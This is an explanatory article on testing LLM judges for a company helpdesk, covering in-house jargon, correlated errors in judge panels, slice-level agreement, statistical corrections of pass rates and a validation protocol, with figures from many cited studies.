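*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a June study from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, found that giving the judge all of a company's policies works badly. The study examined questions that involve several rules at once. For example, a customer with diabetes may ask a food company's chatbot about lunch options. One rule allows the chatbot to describe products and another forbids personal medical advice, so the right answer gives product information without recommending a meal for diabetes.

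Liu and colleagues generated 30 fictional companies with 882 rules and wrote 900 such questions with the help of language models. For each question, they set a "handling contract" in advance that stated what the answer must provide and avoid. They then compared judges with human labels on 200 answers, 115 labeled wrong and 85 right. The kappas in the table are calculated from the counts. The bottom four judges presumably received the contract too.

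| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full policies | 56.5% | 0.21 | 85 of 115 | 2 of 85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, contract | 80.5% | 0.62 | 35 of 115 | 4 of 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0% | 0.61 | 19 of 115 | 19 of 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.59 | 0 of 115 | 38 of 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 0.67 | 32 of 115 | 2 of 85 |
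| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0% | 0.74 | 16 of 115 | 10 of 85 |

With the full policies, Gemini 3 Flash had all the rules it needed but still agreed with people slightly less often than a judge that failed every answer would have. It had trouble finding the relevant rules and working out how they combined. Agreement rose to 80.5% with the contract, in which the relevant rules were already selected and combined.

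The judge still accepted 30.4% of the wrong answers. This affects the study's main result, in which Gemini 3 Flash marked 33.1% of the answers from nine chatbots as failures. If the judge made mistakes at the same rates throughout, the true failure rate would be about 44%. GPT-5.5 caught every wrong answer but rejected 45% of the right ones. A company that worries most about improper disclosures might accept that if it has enough staff to review the rejected answers.

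The human reviewers seem to have used the contracts too. If so, some of the improvement came from giving the judge and the reviewers the same standard, and the comparison can't show whether the contracts were correct. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked 120 contracts and agreed on every one, but the companies were fictional. No employee could say what their policies required.

For the laptop question, the contract could state that the answer must direct the employee to the replacement form and must not recommend a DSR or mention Tom Hale's illness. The judge then doesn't need to know what DSR means. Unlike a reference answer, the contract leaves the wording open, but someone still has to write the contract and update it when the forms change. It therefore suits a fixed set of test questions better than the unpredictable questions employees ask every day.

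### Case fields

For everyday questions, the judge can use information the helpdesk already has. Short queries in Dell's support system averaged 3.5 words, which is rarely enough to show what the customer needs. In the February 2026 study by Chhabra and colleagues, the case fields and earlier conversation showed the judge what the problem was and which steps had already been tried.

Of the 60 replies that two experts checked, half answered short queries and half answered long ones. Besides the 91% agreement on identifiers, GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time on whether the documents supported the reply and 84% on whether the reply fitted the case and would probably resolve it. Most disagreements involved partly correct fixes or identifiers that the reply mentioned only indirectly. The researchers probably left out some split votes, since two experts have no majority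 when they disagree and 84% of 60 isn't a whole number. Leaving those votes out would tend to make agreement look higher than it was.

The experts saw the same case fields and retrieved documents as the judge, so the check shows how similarly they used that information but not whether it was sufficient. If an employee files a case under "laptop repair" when the machine needs replacing, the judge and the experts could both approve a DSR. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on good case fields.

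The researchers also repeated the evaluation with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. It ranked the two assistants in the same order as GPT-4 did, but all its average scores were lower. A company that changes its judge therefore has to reset its pass mark.

In the laptop example, the case description "motherboard failed, replacement approved" would show what the employee needs. The search would also have to find a page that explains the DSR form for the judge to recognize that it's the wrong one. Dell's rule against outside knowledge should at least make the judge less likely to invent a meaning for "DSR".

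### Learning from reviewers' verdicts

Reviewers can't always explain their standard in a rubric, but they may have graded hundreds of answers. In prompt tuning, software tries different instructions for the judge, compares its scores on those answers with the reviewers' grades, and keeps the prompt that matches best. It may also add some of the graded answers to the prompt as examples.

*RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to GPT-4o mini, using 500 labelled items for tuning and another 500 for testing. For scoring correctness, rewriting the instructions raised the judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.874 to 0.887, and adding eight examples raised it to 0.894. The gain is small and may be partly due to chance. For deciding whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question, all three tuning methods lowered the correlation, from 0.700 to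 between 0.632 and 0.670. Untuned Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.752. Dev and colleagues also had poor results with the same tuning software, DSPy, which often overfitted to their artificial tuning examples.

A more serious problem is that Gao and colleagues designed their system for military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering, but tuned the correctness judge on pairs of general English sentences from news headlines, image captions and online forums. The labels were also people's ratings of how similar the sentences in each pair were, which is different from correctness. "Send the form to Priya" and "Send the form to Tom" are very similar, but only one may be right. A correlation of 0.894 on such sentences is little evidence of how well the judge handles army abbreviations such as ORP, for "objective rally point", which appears in one of the study's source documents.

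Prompt tuning would teach the judge about DSR only if the labelled examples included the term, and then writing a definition would be simpler. Prompt tuning seems more useful for preferences that reviewers struggle to describe, such as how much explanation a new employee needs.

Fine-tuning also uses examples, but it changes the model itself instead of its prompt. In experiments by Zouhar and colleagues, training the COMET metric on human judgments of biomedical translations improved it, but training it on more biomedical text did not. A company that wants its judge to grade like its reviewers should therefore train the judge on the reviewers' verdicts, not just on internal documents.

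A model trained for a particular kind of judgment won't necessarily do better than a general model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared their judges with two widely used toxicity classifiers, which underrated toxicity by 1.03 and 0.82 points on the seven-point scale, while the general judges were off by an average of 0.16. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because at least one classifier estimates the probability that a text is toxic rather than how toxic it is. Neither classifier had been trained on the study's own ratings, whereas a judge fine-tuned for one workplace would be trained on that workplace's ratings. More direct evidence is scarce, and Benzine and colleagues list fine-tuning a judge to match drilling experts as future work.

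After enough examples, a fine-tuned judge might learn that reviewers reject answers that suggest a DSR for replacements. If the IT department later extended the form to cover replacements, correcting a glossary entry would take a minute, but the fine-tuned judge would probably keep rejecting those answers until someone retrained it.

### Why a panel can't outvote a shared gap

Developers like panels of judges because a majority vote can be more accurate than a single judge. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But language models often make the same mistakes, which makes the majority less accurate than that.

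*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 pairs was the most common choice among 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have been right about 94% of the time.

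The average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and the best, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A company without labelled examples wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel can still protect it from choosing a poor one.

Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

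n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if their errors were independent, even when the method could use the correct answers.

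All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, so no way of weighting their votes could have recovered the right label. On these pairs, they wrongly chose "contradiction" especially often. The cause may be a shared standard for what counts as a contradiction rather than a failure to understand the sentences, particularly since the study deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about.

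Panels do help when judges err in different directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models' scores reduced their average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment, because some models tended to rate too high and others too low. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was too strict and Claude Opus 4.7 too lenient, so they might also balance each other. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), panels of cheaper models agreed less with developers about which texts were poor than panels of frontier models did.

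Agreement between judges is also a risky substitute for human labels. In the exam task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 versions of their judges agreed on it. This rule determined 553 of the 600 labels. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges would have counted as a right answer, so the reported average accuracy of 96.5% is probably too high.

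Suppose nine judges grade "File a DSR" without a glossary. Six read it as "device service request" and pass the answer, while three read it as "data subject request" and fail it. The majority is wrong, and the other three reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The split at least gives the company a reason to ask someone in IT. If all nine had chosen "device service request", the answer would have passed with no sign of doubt. In Kohli's main test, the panel was unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them. Giving all nine judges the full glossary entry would probably correct their verdicts, but one judge with the same entry might do just as well.

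## Testing a judge before using it in a professional field

A company that adds its glossary to a judge's prompt still has to find out whether the verdicts are now right. It is tempting to skip this step because published tests seem to have settled the matter already. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On general tests, LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.
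2. Answers in our field resemble the answers in those tests.
3. Therefore the judge will agree with our experts.

The claim about general tests holds on average. On the chat questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote, GPT-4 agreed with human voters slightly more often than the voters agreed with each other. The argument usually fails because the general test doesn't resemble the professional work. Grading those chat answers didn't require a company's glossary or its access rules. Even a test on the right subject can lack what makes the work hard to grade. An exam on telecoms standards is full of acronyms, but their definitions are public, so a good result is very little evidence of how a judge will handle a company's internal acronym such as "DSR".

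On the tasks in *PRBench*, most of the language-model judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In *ProfBench* (2025), which uses rubrics that call for professional knowledge, the overall scores that a judge and human professionals gave to three models differed by only 0.7% to 1.3%, although close totals can hide errors on individual answers that cancel out. Both tests give the judge detailed written criteria, so much of its job is to check whether an answer contains a stated point. A helpdesk can reasonably hope for similar agreement if its experts have written similar criteria for each question, but not if it just asks the judge to "rate helpfulness".

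### Looking at slices

Suppose reviewers and the judge both grade 200 helpdesk answers. They agree on 171 of the 180 ordinary answers (95%) but only 10 of the 20 that contain in-house terms (50%). Overall agreement is 181 out of 200, or 90.5%. A manager who saw only that figure would probably approve the judge, even though its agreement with reviewers on the answers with in-house terms might be no better than chance.

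Twenty answers are also too few to show how bad the problem is. With 10 agreements out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. Narrowing it to 10 points either side takes about 100 answers. If in-house terms appear in one answer out of ten, a random sample would need 1,000 answers to include that many. The company should therefore select answers with in-house terms deliberately and weight the results afterwards. Overall agreement is 0.9 times the agreement rate on ordinary answers plus 0.1 times the rate on answers with in-house terms.

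Agreement between a judge and human experts can also be measured separately for each grading criterion. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of models that draft appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 of the cases a language-model judge had graded. The model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.77 for verdict consistency but only 0.45 for factual consistency. The paper calls the alignment robust, but the lower figure is more relevant to a lawyer who mainly wants to catch factual errors.

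Sometimes a few criteria cause many of a judge's errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Rewriting five items takes much less work than replacing a judge. But a company should decide how to group the answers before it looks at the results, because if it divides 200 answers in enough different ways, some groups will look terrible by chance.

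Zhu also warns against statistics that seem to measure a judge without human labels. One popular coefficient measures how consistently the checklist lines rank the answers. It came to 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. The value depended mostly on how much the answers varied in quality.

### What Orange's test found

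Brabant's July 2026 study at Orange tested ready-made metrics on the company's own documents. Employees divided the documents into pages of at most 1,000 words and wrote 96 questions in French, most with a reference answer and the passages that support it. Some were yes-or-no questions, and others asked how to do something or what happens if a customer objects. Fifteen had no answer in the documents, so the assistant was supposed to say that it didn't know.

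The two employees whose scores correlated at 0.85 were specialists in language technology, and one had helped write the questions. They were well qualified to compare an answer with a reference, but an expert in customer contracts might have graded some answers differently.

Brabant compared the average human scores with metrics from four open-source libraries, Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik. RAGChecker's metrics, which compare the answer with a reference answer, correlated very strongly with the human scores. METEOR, a much older metric based on matching words, did surprisingly well. Metrics that don't use the reference answer, such as those for faithfulness and hallucination, correlated only weakly. A helpdesk that chose a faithfulness metric to save its experts the work of providing reference answers would have learned little about which answers were good.

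All of these figures are imprecise because they are based on only 96 questions. If the measured correlation is 0.7, for instance, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.79. Brabant did not set out to rank the libraries and warns that the results depend heavily on the study's design.

RAGChecker's "claim recall" measures whether the retrieved passages contain the points in the reference answer. It ignores what the assistant wrote, yet it correlated at close to 0.7 with the human scores for the assistant's answers. A direct count of how much of the right passage the search had found correlated with those scores at only 0.35. Brabant doubts that claim recall is simply a much better measure of the search, and suggests that it partly reflects how easy the question is. For example, "What is the helpdesk's phone number?" is easy to look up and to answer, while "Who approves a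 replacement when my manager is away?" may be hard to look up and to answer.

The study can't separate question difficulty from answer quality because it tested only one assistant. Brabant recommends having at least two systems answer every question and checking whether the metric scores the answer that people prefer higher. Since both systems answer the same question, its difficulty can't explain why one answer scores higher. A test with one system can still rule out a metric that hardly correlates with the reviewers' ratings, because that metric isn't measuring what they measure.

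The choice of statistic can change the result as much as the choice of metric. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) at Bloomberg Law compared GPT-4o with human raters on a four-point scale. Agreement was 0.35 by Cohen's kappa but 0.78 by Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance. The researchers prefer AC2 because kappa can be misleadingly low when most ratings are the same. Part of the gap is probably because this version of AC2, like weighted kappa, gives credit for near misses. A company should choose its statistic before it sees the scores.

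### Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still help to estimate how many answers are good, as long as the company knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Two rates matter. The true-accept rate is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the false-accept rate is the share of bad answers that it passes. If T is the true pass rate, the judge will pass

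observed = T × true-accept rate + (1 − T) × false-accept rate

of all the answers. Solving for T gives

T = (observed − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the helpdesk's answers and its true-accept rate is 95%. If its false-accept rate is 40%, the true pass rate is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 73%. If its false-accept rate is 60%, the same reported 80% corresponds to a true pass rate of (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 57%.

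Overall agreement can't replace these two rates. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge checking whether descriptions were faithful agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses. It had labelled every response faithful, including the three that weren't. Both its rates in that sample were 100%, so the formula would divide by zero, and its verdicts gave no information about how many descriptions were faithful.

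The correction is also less precise than it looks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for its margin of error. Suppose the company estimates the two rates from 200 randomly chosen answers that reviewers have graded, and the judge then grades an unlimited number of other answers. The 73% would have a margin of about 8 points either way, and the 57% about 14. If the company ignored the judge's verdicts and used the reviewers' pass rate on the same 200 answers, the margins would be only 6 and 7 points.

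Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the corrected score to beat the human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time when half the answers are good, and about 89% when 80% of them are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another test of chat answers, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. Whether the corrected score beats the human labels depends on the task as well as the judge, so a company has to check this on its own answers.

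The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. The share of good answers may change, but the judge must still catch the same share of the bad ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be when this assumption is false. Two judges marked answers to biology exam questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one of the judges, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. That judge's true-accept rate exceeded its false-accept rate by 38 points on Qwen's answers but by only 9 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero.

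Separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. For a judge this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favorable result. The helpdesk faces the same risk when it replaces its assistant's model, because error rates measured on the old assistant's answers may not apply to the new one's. The rates can also shift when the questions change. If answers with in-house terms grow from a tenth of the total to a third, the judge's overall false-accept rate will rise even if the rate for each type of answer stays the same.

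### How many human labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two ingredients, a large set of answers that only the judge has graded and a small set that reviewers have graded too, but it corrects the average directly. The estimate is

estimated pass rate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (reviewers' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the small set)

If the judge passes 80% of 5,000 answers, and on 200 others it passes 82% while the reviewers pass 74%, the estimated reviewer pass rate is 80% + (74% − 82%), or 72%. A refined version multiplies both of the judge's pass rates by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is high when the judge is good and falls to 0 when its verdicts are unrelated to the reviewers'. At 0, the estimate is just the reviewers' pass rate on the 200 answers, so with enough labels a poor judge neither improves nor worsens the estimate.

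In the earlier example, this method would make the 200 human labels as informative as about 320 if the false-accept rate were 40%, or about 246 if it were 60%. The labelled answers must be a random sample of the ones the company wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased when the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the answers being measured, but the Rogan–Gladen correction is not. A company that has deliberately collected difficult answers should therefore make a separate estimate for each slice and combine the estimates.

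*Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, a French study by Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025), tried the method on due diligence, in which an investor examines a company's documents before buying it. The study evaluated Alban, a GPT-4 assistant that an international investment fund uses to search such documents. The researchers loaded Alban with 300 documents from an IT consultancy and asked it 121 questions about finance, human resources (HR) and IT, 20 times each because its answers varied. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was free of irrelevant material and whether the cited sources supported each sentence. Human annotators applied the same instructions to a sample.

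The judge greatly overestimated relevance. The annotators found that only 32% of the IT answers stayed entirely on topic, about half the judge's figure. The table compares agreement with the level expected by chance. It also gives the number of human labels used and the number that would have been needed for the same precision without the judge.

| Criterion and subject | Agreement | By chance | Human labels | Worth with the judge |
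|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, finance | 69% | 62% | 29 | 32 |
| Relevance, IT | 50% | 43% | 30 | 30 |
| Relevance, HR | 59% | 61% | 29 | 29 |
| Support, finance | 79% | 67% | 140 | 156 |
| Support, IT | 80% | 73% | 141 | 142 |
| Support, HR | 88% | 82% | 139 | 162 |

The judge's relevance verdicts on 325 HR answers added no precision to an estimate based on 29 human labels. At best, the judge made 139 human labels as precise as 162. Martinon and colleagues simulated a case with 140 human labels and a true rate of 80%. The judge would have had to agree with people 93% of the time to cut the margin of error from 7 percentage points to 4, which would have made the 140 labels as precise as 375. The researchers conclude that writing a prompt that reaches that level of agreement can take longer than another session of human grading.

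The judge is an old model, and the agreement figures for relevance come from about 30 answers per subject, so a company today might well do better. The annotators were also the researchers, and each later annotator reviewed the earlier one's work, so nobody knows how well they would have agreed independently. We would most expect an outside judge to struggle with whether answers are complete, but the researchers did not try to measure this because it would have taken very specialised business knowledge.

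Better judges will help, but there is a mathematical limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that the most a judge can multiply the value of human labels by is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the true ones. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the assistant answers correctly. The multiplier is then at most two. If the helpdesk's assistant is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with the experts 88% of the time, 100 human labels can't be worth more than 200, however many thousands of answers the judge grades.

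The proof covers methods that give an unbiased estimate from randomly sampled answers. It doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, so a judge that has an expert's reference answer or a list of required points may save far more. In the researchers' experiments with exam questions and chat answers, where the judge gave pass-or-fail verdicts, the multiplier exceeded two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The limit matters more as assistants improve, because a judge has to improve too to stay as useful.

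Dorner and colleagues also explain why a high agreement rate guarantees little. A judge that passes everything can reach 95% agreement without reducing the number of labels needed. A judge with 95% agreement can overstate or understate a pass rate by up to five points, so it could rank two assistants in the wrong order if their pass rates differ by less than ten points.

### Can the judge replace a reviewer?

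All these corrections improve an average, but a helpdesk that wants a judge to approve individual answers needs to know whether the judge could take a reviewer's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people and the judge grade the same 50 to 100 answers. The test leaves out one reviewer at a time and compares both that reviewer's grades and the judge's with those of the remaining reviewers.

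Suppose two IT technicians pass an answer, a third fails it and the judge passes it. When the test leaves out the third technician, the judge matches both of the others and the technician matches neither, so the judge does better on that answer. Over all the answers, the test calculates how often the judge and that technician each did at least as well as the other. It then repeats this for the other two technicians. The judge passes if it does about as well as, or better than, at least half of the technicians, after a statistical correction for multiple comparisons.

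"Holding its own" includes an allowance for the judge being cheaper, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 20 percentage points for expert reviewers. A judge that did at least as well as the technician on 75% of the answers could pass even if the technician did at least as well as the judge on 88%. That may be acceptable for spotting badly written answers, but a company would probably want a much smaller allowance for catching answers that disclose someone's medical leave. The researchers say the consequences of mistakes can influence the choice.

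They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from the time of GPT-4o. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models passed on a sample from MT-Bench, the question set that had helped establish the idea that judges match people. The human graders there agreed with each other only 66% of the time, which makes the test hard to pass, so the failure doesn't prove the judges were bad. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on criteria about colour but had trouble with shape. The researchers recommend testing each field separately and reporting how many it passes, and a helpdesk can do the same with its slices.

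Three qualified reviewers may be impossible to find for in-house terms if only one technician really knows the forms. The researchers suggest treating that technician's verdicts as correct, recruiting less qualified colleagues, and testing whether the judge matches the technician better than the colleagues do.

### A paired test for jargon

A low score on the in-house slice shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, because answers with in-house terms may also be longer or come from harder questions. A more direct test changes only the term in an answer.

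For an employee with a cracked laptop screen, the correct answer is "File a DSR". In one version, the tester replaces DSR with a related but wrong term, such as the abbreviation for the company's hardware order form. In another, the tester keeps DSR and explains it: "File a DSR (the form for desk-side repairs)". The experts and the judge grade every version without seeing them side by side. The table shows what some of the possible results would suggest.

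| Change to the answer | Experts | Judge | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right form to wrong form | Pass, then fail | Pass both times | It can't tell the forms apart |
| Right form to wrong form | Pass, then fail | Fail both times | It misreads the right term or objects to something else |
| Explanation added | Pass both times | Fail, then pass | It didn't know the term, or it expects answers to explain terms |
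| Explanation added | Pass both times | Fail both times | The term is probably not the problem |

The result in the third row has two possible explanations, which one more test can separate. The tester adds the glossary entry to the judge's prompt and restores the original answer. If the judge now passes the answer, it was missing a definition. If it still fails the answer and passes only those that contain the explanation, it is applying a different standard from the experts. Repeating the test with public technical terms shows whether the judge lacks general knowledge of the field or only the company's own information.

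*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses a similar design, with small edits, at least six families of judge models and at least four subject areas. It counts a pair only when most of the human labels confirm that the edit had the intended effect. This check is worth copying because testers can be wrong about their own edits. About one competent reader in three disagreed with the others on whether a more precise name changes a sentence's claim. The study also discarded about a quarter of its pairs before anyone labelled them, mostly because the edit had changed the length too much. Adding an explanation always makes an answer longer, so the helpdesk should include some pairs in which the extra words explain a term that everyone knows.

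A judge may also give a different verdict when it grades the same answer again. Grading some answers twice shows how often that happens, and only changes beyond that rate count as evidence. Fifty pairs are enough to start with. If the experts' verdict changes in all 50 and the judge's changes in 30, the judge detects about 60% of the wrong terms, with a confidence interval from 46% to 72%. The figure is useful for diagnosis, but it shouldn't go directly into the correction formula, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the assistant's real ones.

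The method also works for private information. If the answer contains Priya Nair's bank details and the tester changes only the recipient, from a payroll officer to a curious colleague, the verdict should change from pass to fail.

### A protocol for the helpdesk

The company should first have three people who know the work grade each answer separately, before they see the judge's grade. The reviewers' agreement with each other sets the standard for the judge. IT staff can decide whether the form is right, but someone responsible for personnel records should grade disclosures. Where reviewers disagree, they consult the glossary or the policy before voting. In the medical studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, some experts wrote reference answers in advance, some graded the same outputs as the judge, and some only looked over a sample of the judge's work afterwards. Li, Akhtar and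 colleagues consider reference answers the strongest check.

Next, the company chooses its slices, which for the helpdesk might be ordinary answers, public technical terms, in-house terms, private information and requests that the assistant should refuse. If three reviewers each spend two minutes on every answer, grading 100 answers per slice takes 50 hours in total. Fifty answers per slice would halve that time and still reveal a serious problem. At least two assistants, or two versions of one, should answer each question, so that the judge can't score well just by recognising easy questions.

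Software can help choose which answers people grade. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them over the whole collection. Human graders then label only that sample. On 15 datasets, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary random selection with 32.5% fewer human labels. However, it estimates overall correlation and relies on other models to show where the judge is unusual. Other models can misread DSR in the same way as the judge, so the helpdesk should choose its in-house slice by searching for the terms.

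Before the test, the company sets acceptable levels of false accepts and false rejects for each slice. It then reports the two separately, with confidence intervals. If reviewers find only 50 improper disclosures and the judge catches all of them, its false-accept rate could still be as high as 6% because the sample is so small. When false accepts are the greater danger, reviewers have to check a sample of the answers the judge passed.

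The report also needs a count, for each slice, of the answers that the judge refused to score or scored in an unusable form, because an overall rate can hide where these failures are concentrated. In Zhu's test, the software couldn't read the judge's output for 30 of 210 answers (14%). All 30 belonged to three of the 15 questions, and two of those questions had no usable scores left.

The company should keep some of the graded answers out of the judge's prompt and any prompt tuning, so that it can test later versions of the judge on answers that weren't used to develop them. If the judge model or its prompt changes, the new judge can grade the stored answers again without new labels. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it makes sense to repeat this run every month or so. If the assistant changes, reviewers have to grade a new sample of its answers, since Fiedler's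 results show that a judge can be much worse at grading one model than another. If the company's own rules change, reviewers must regrade every stored answer that the change affects.
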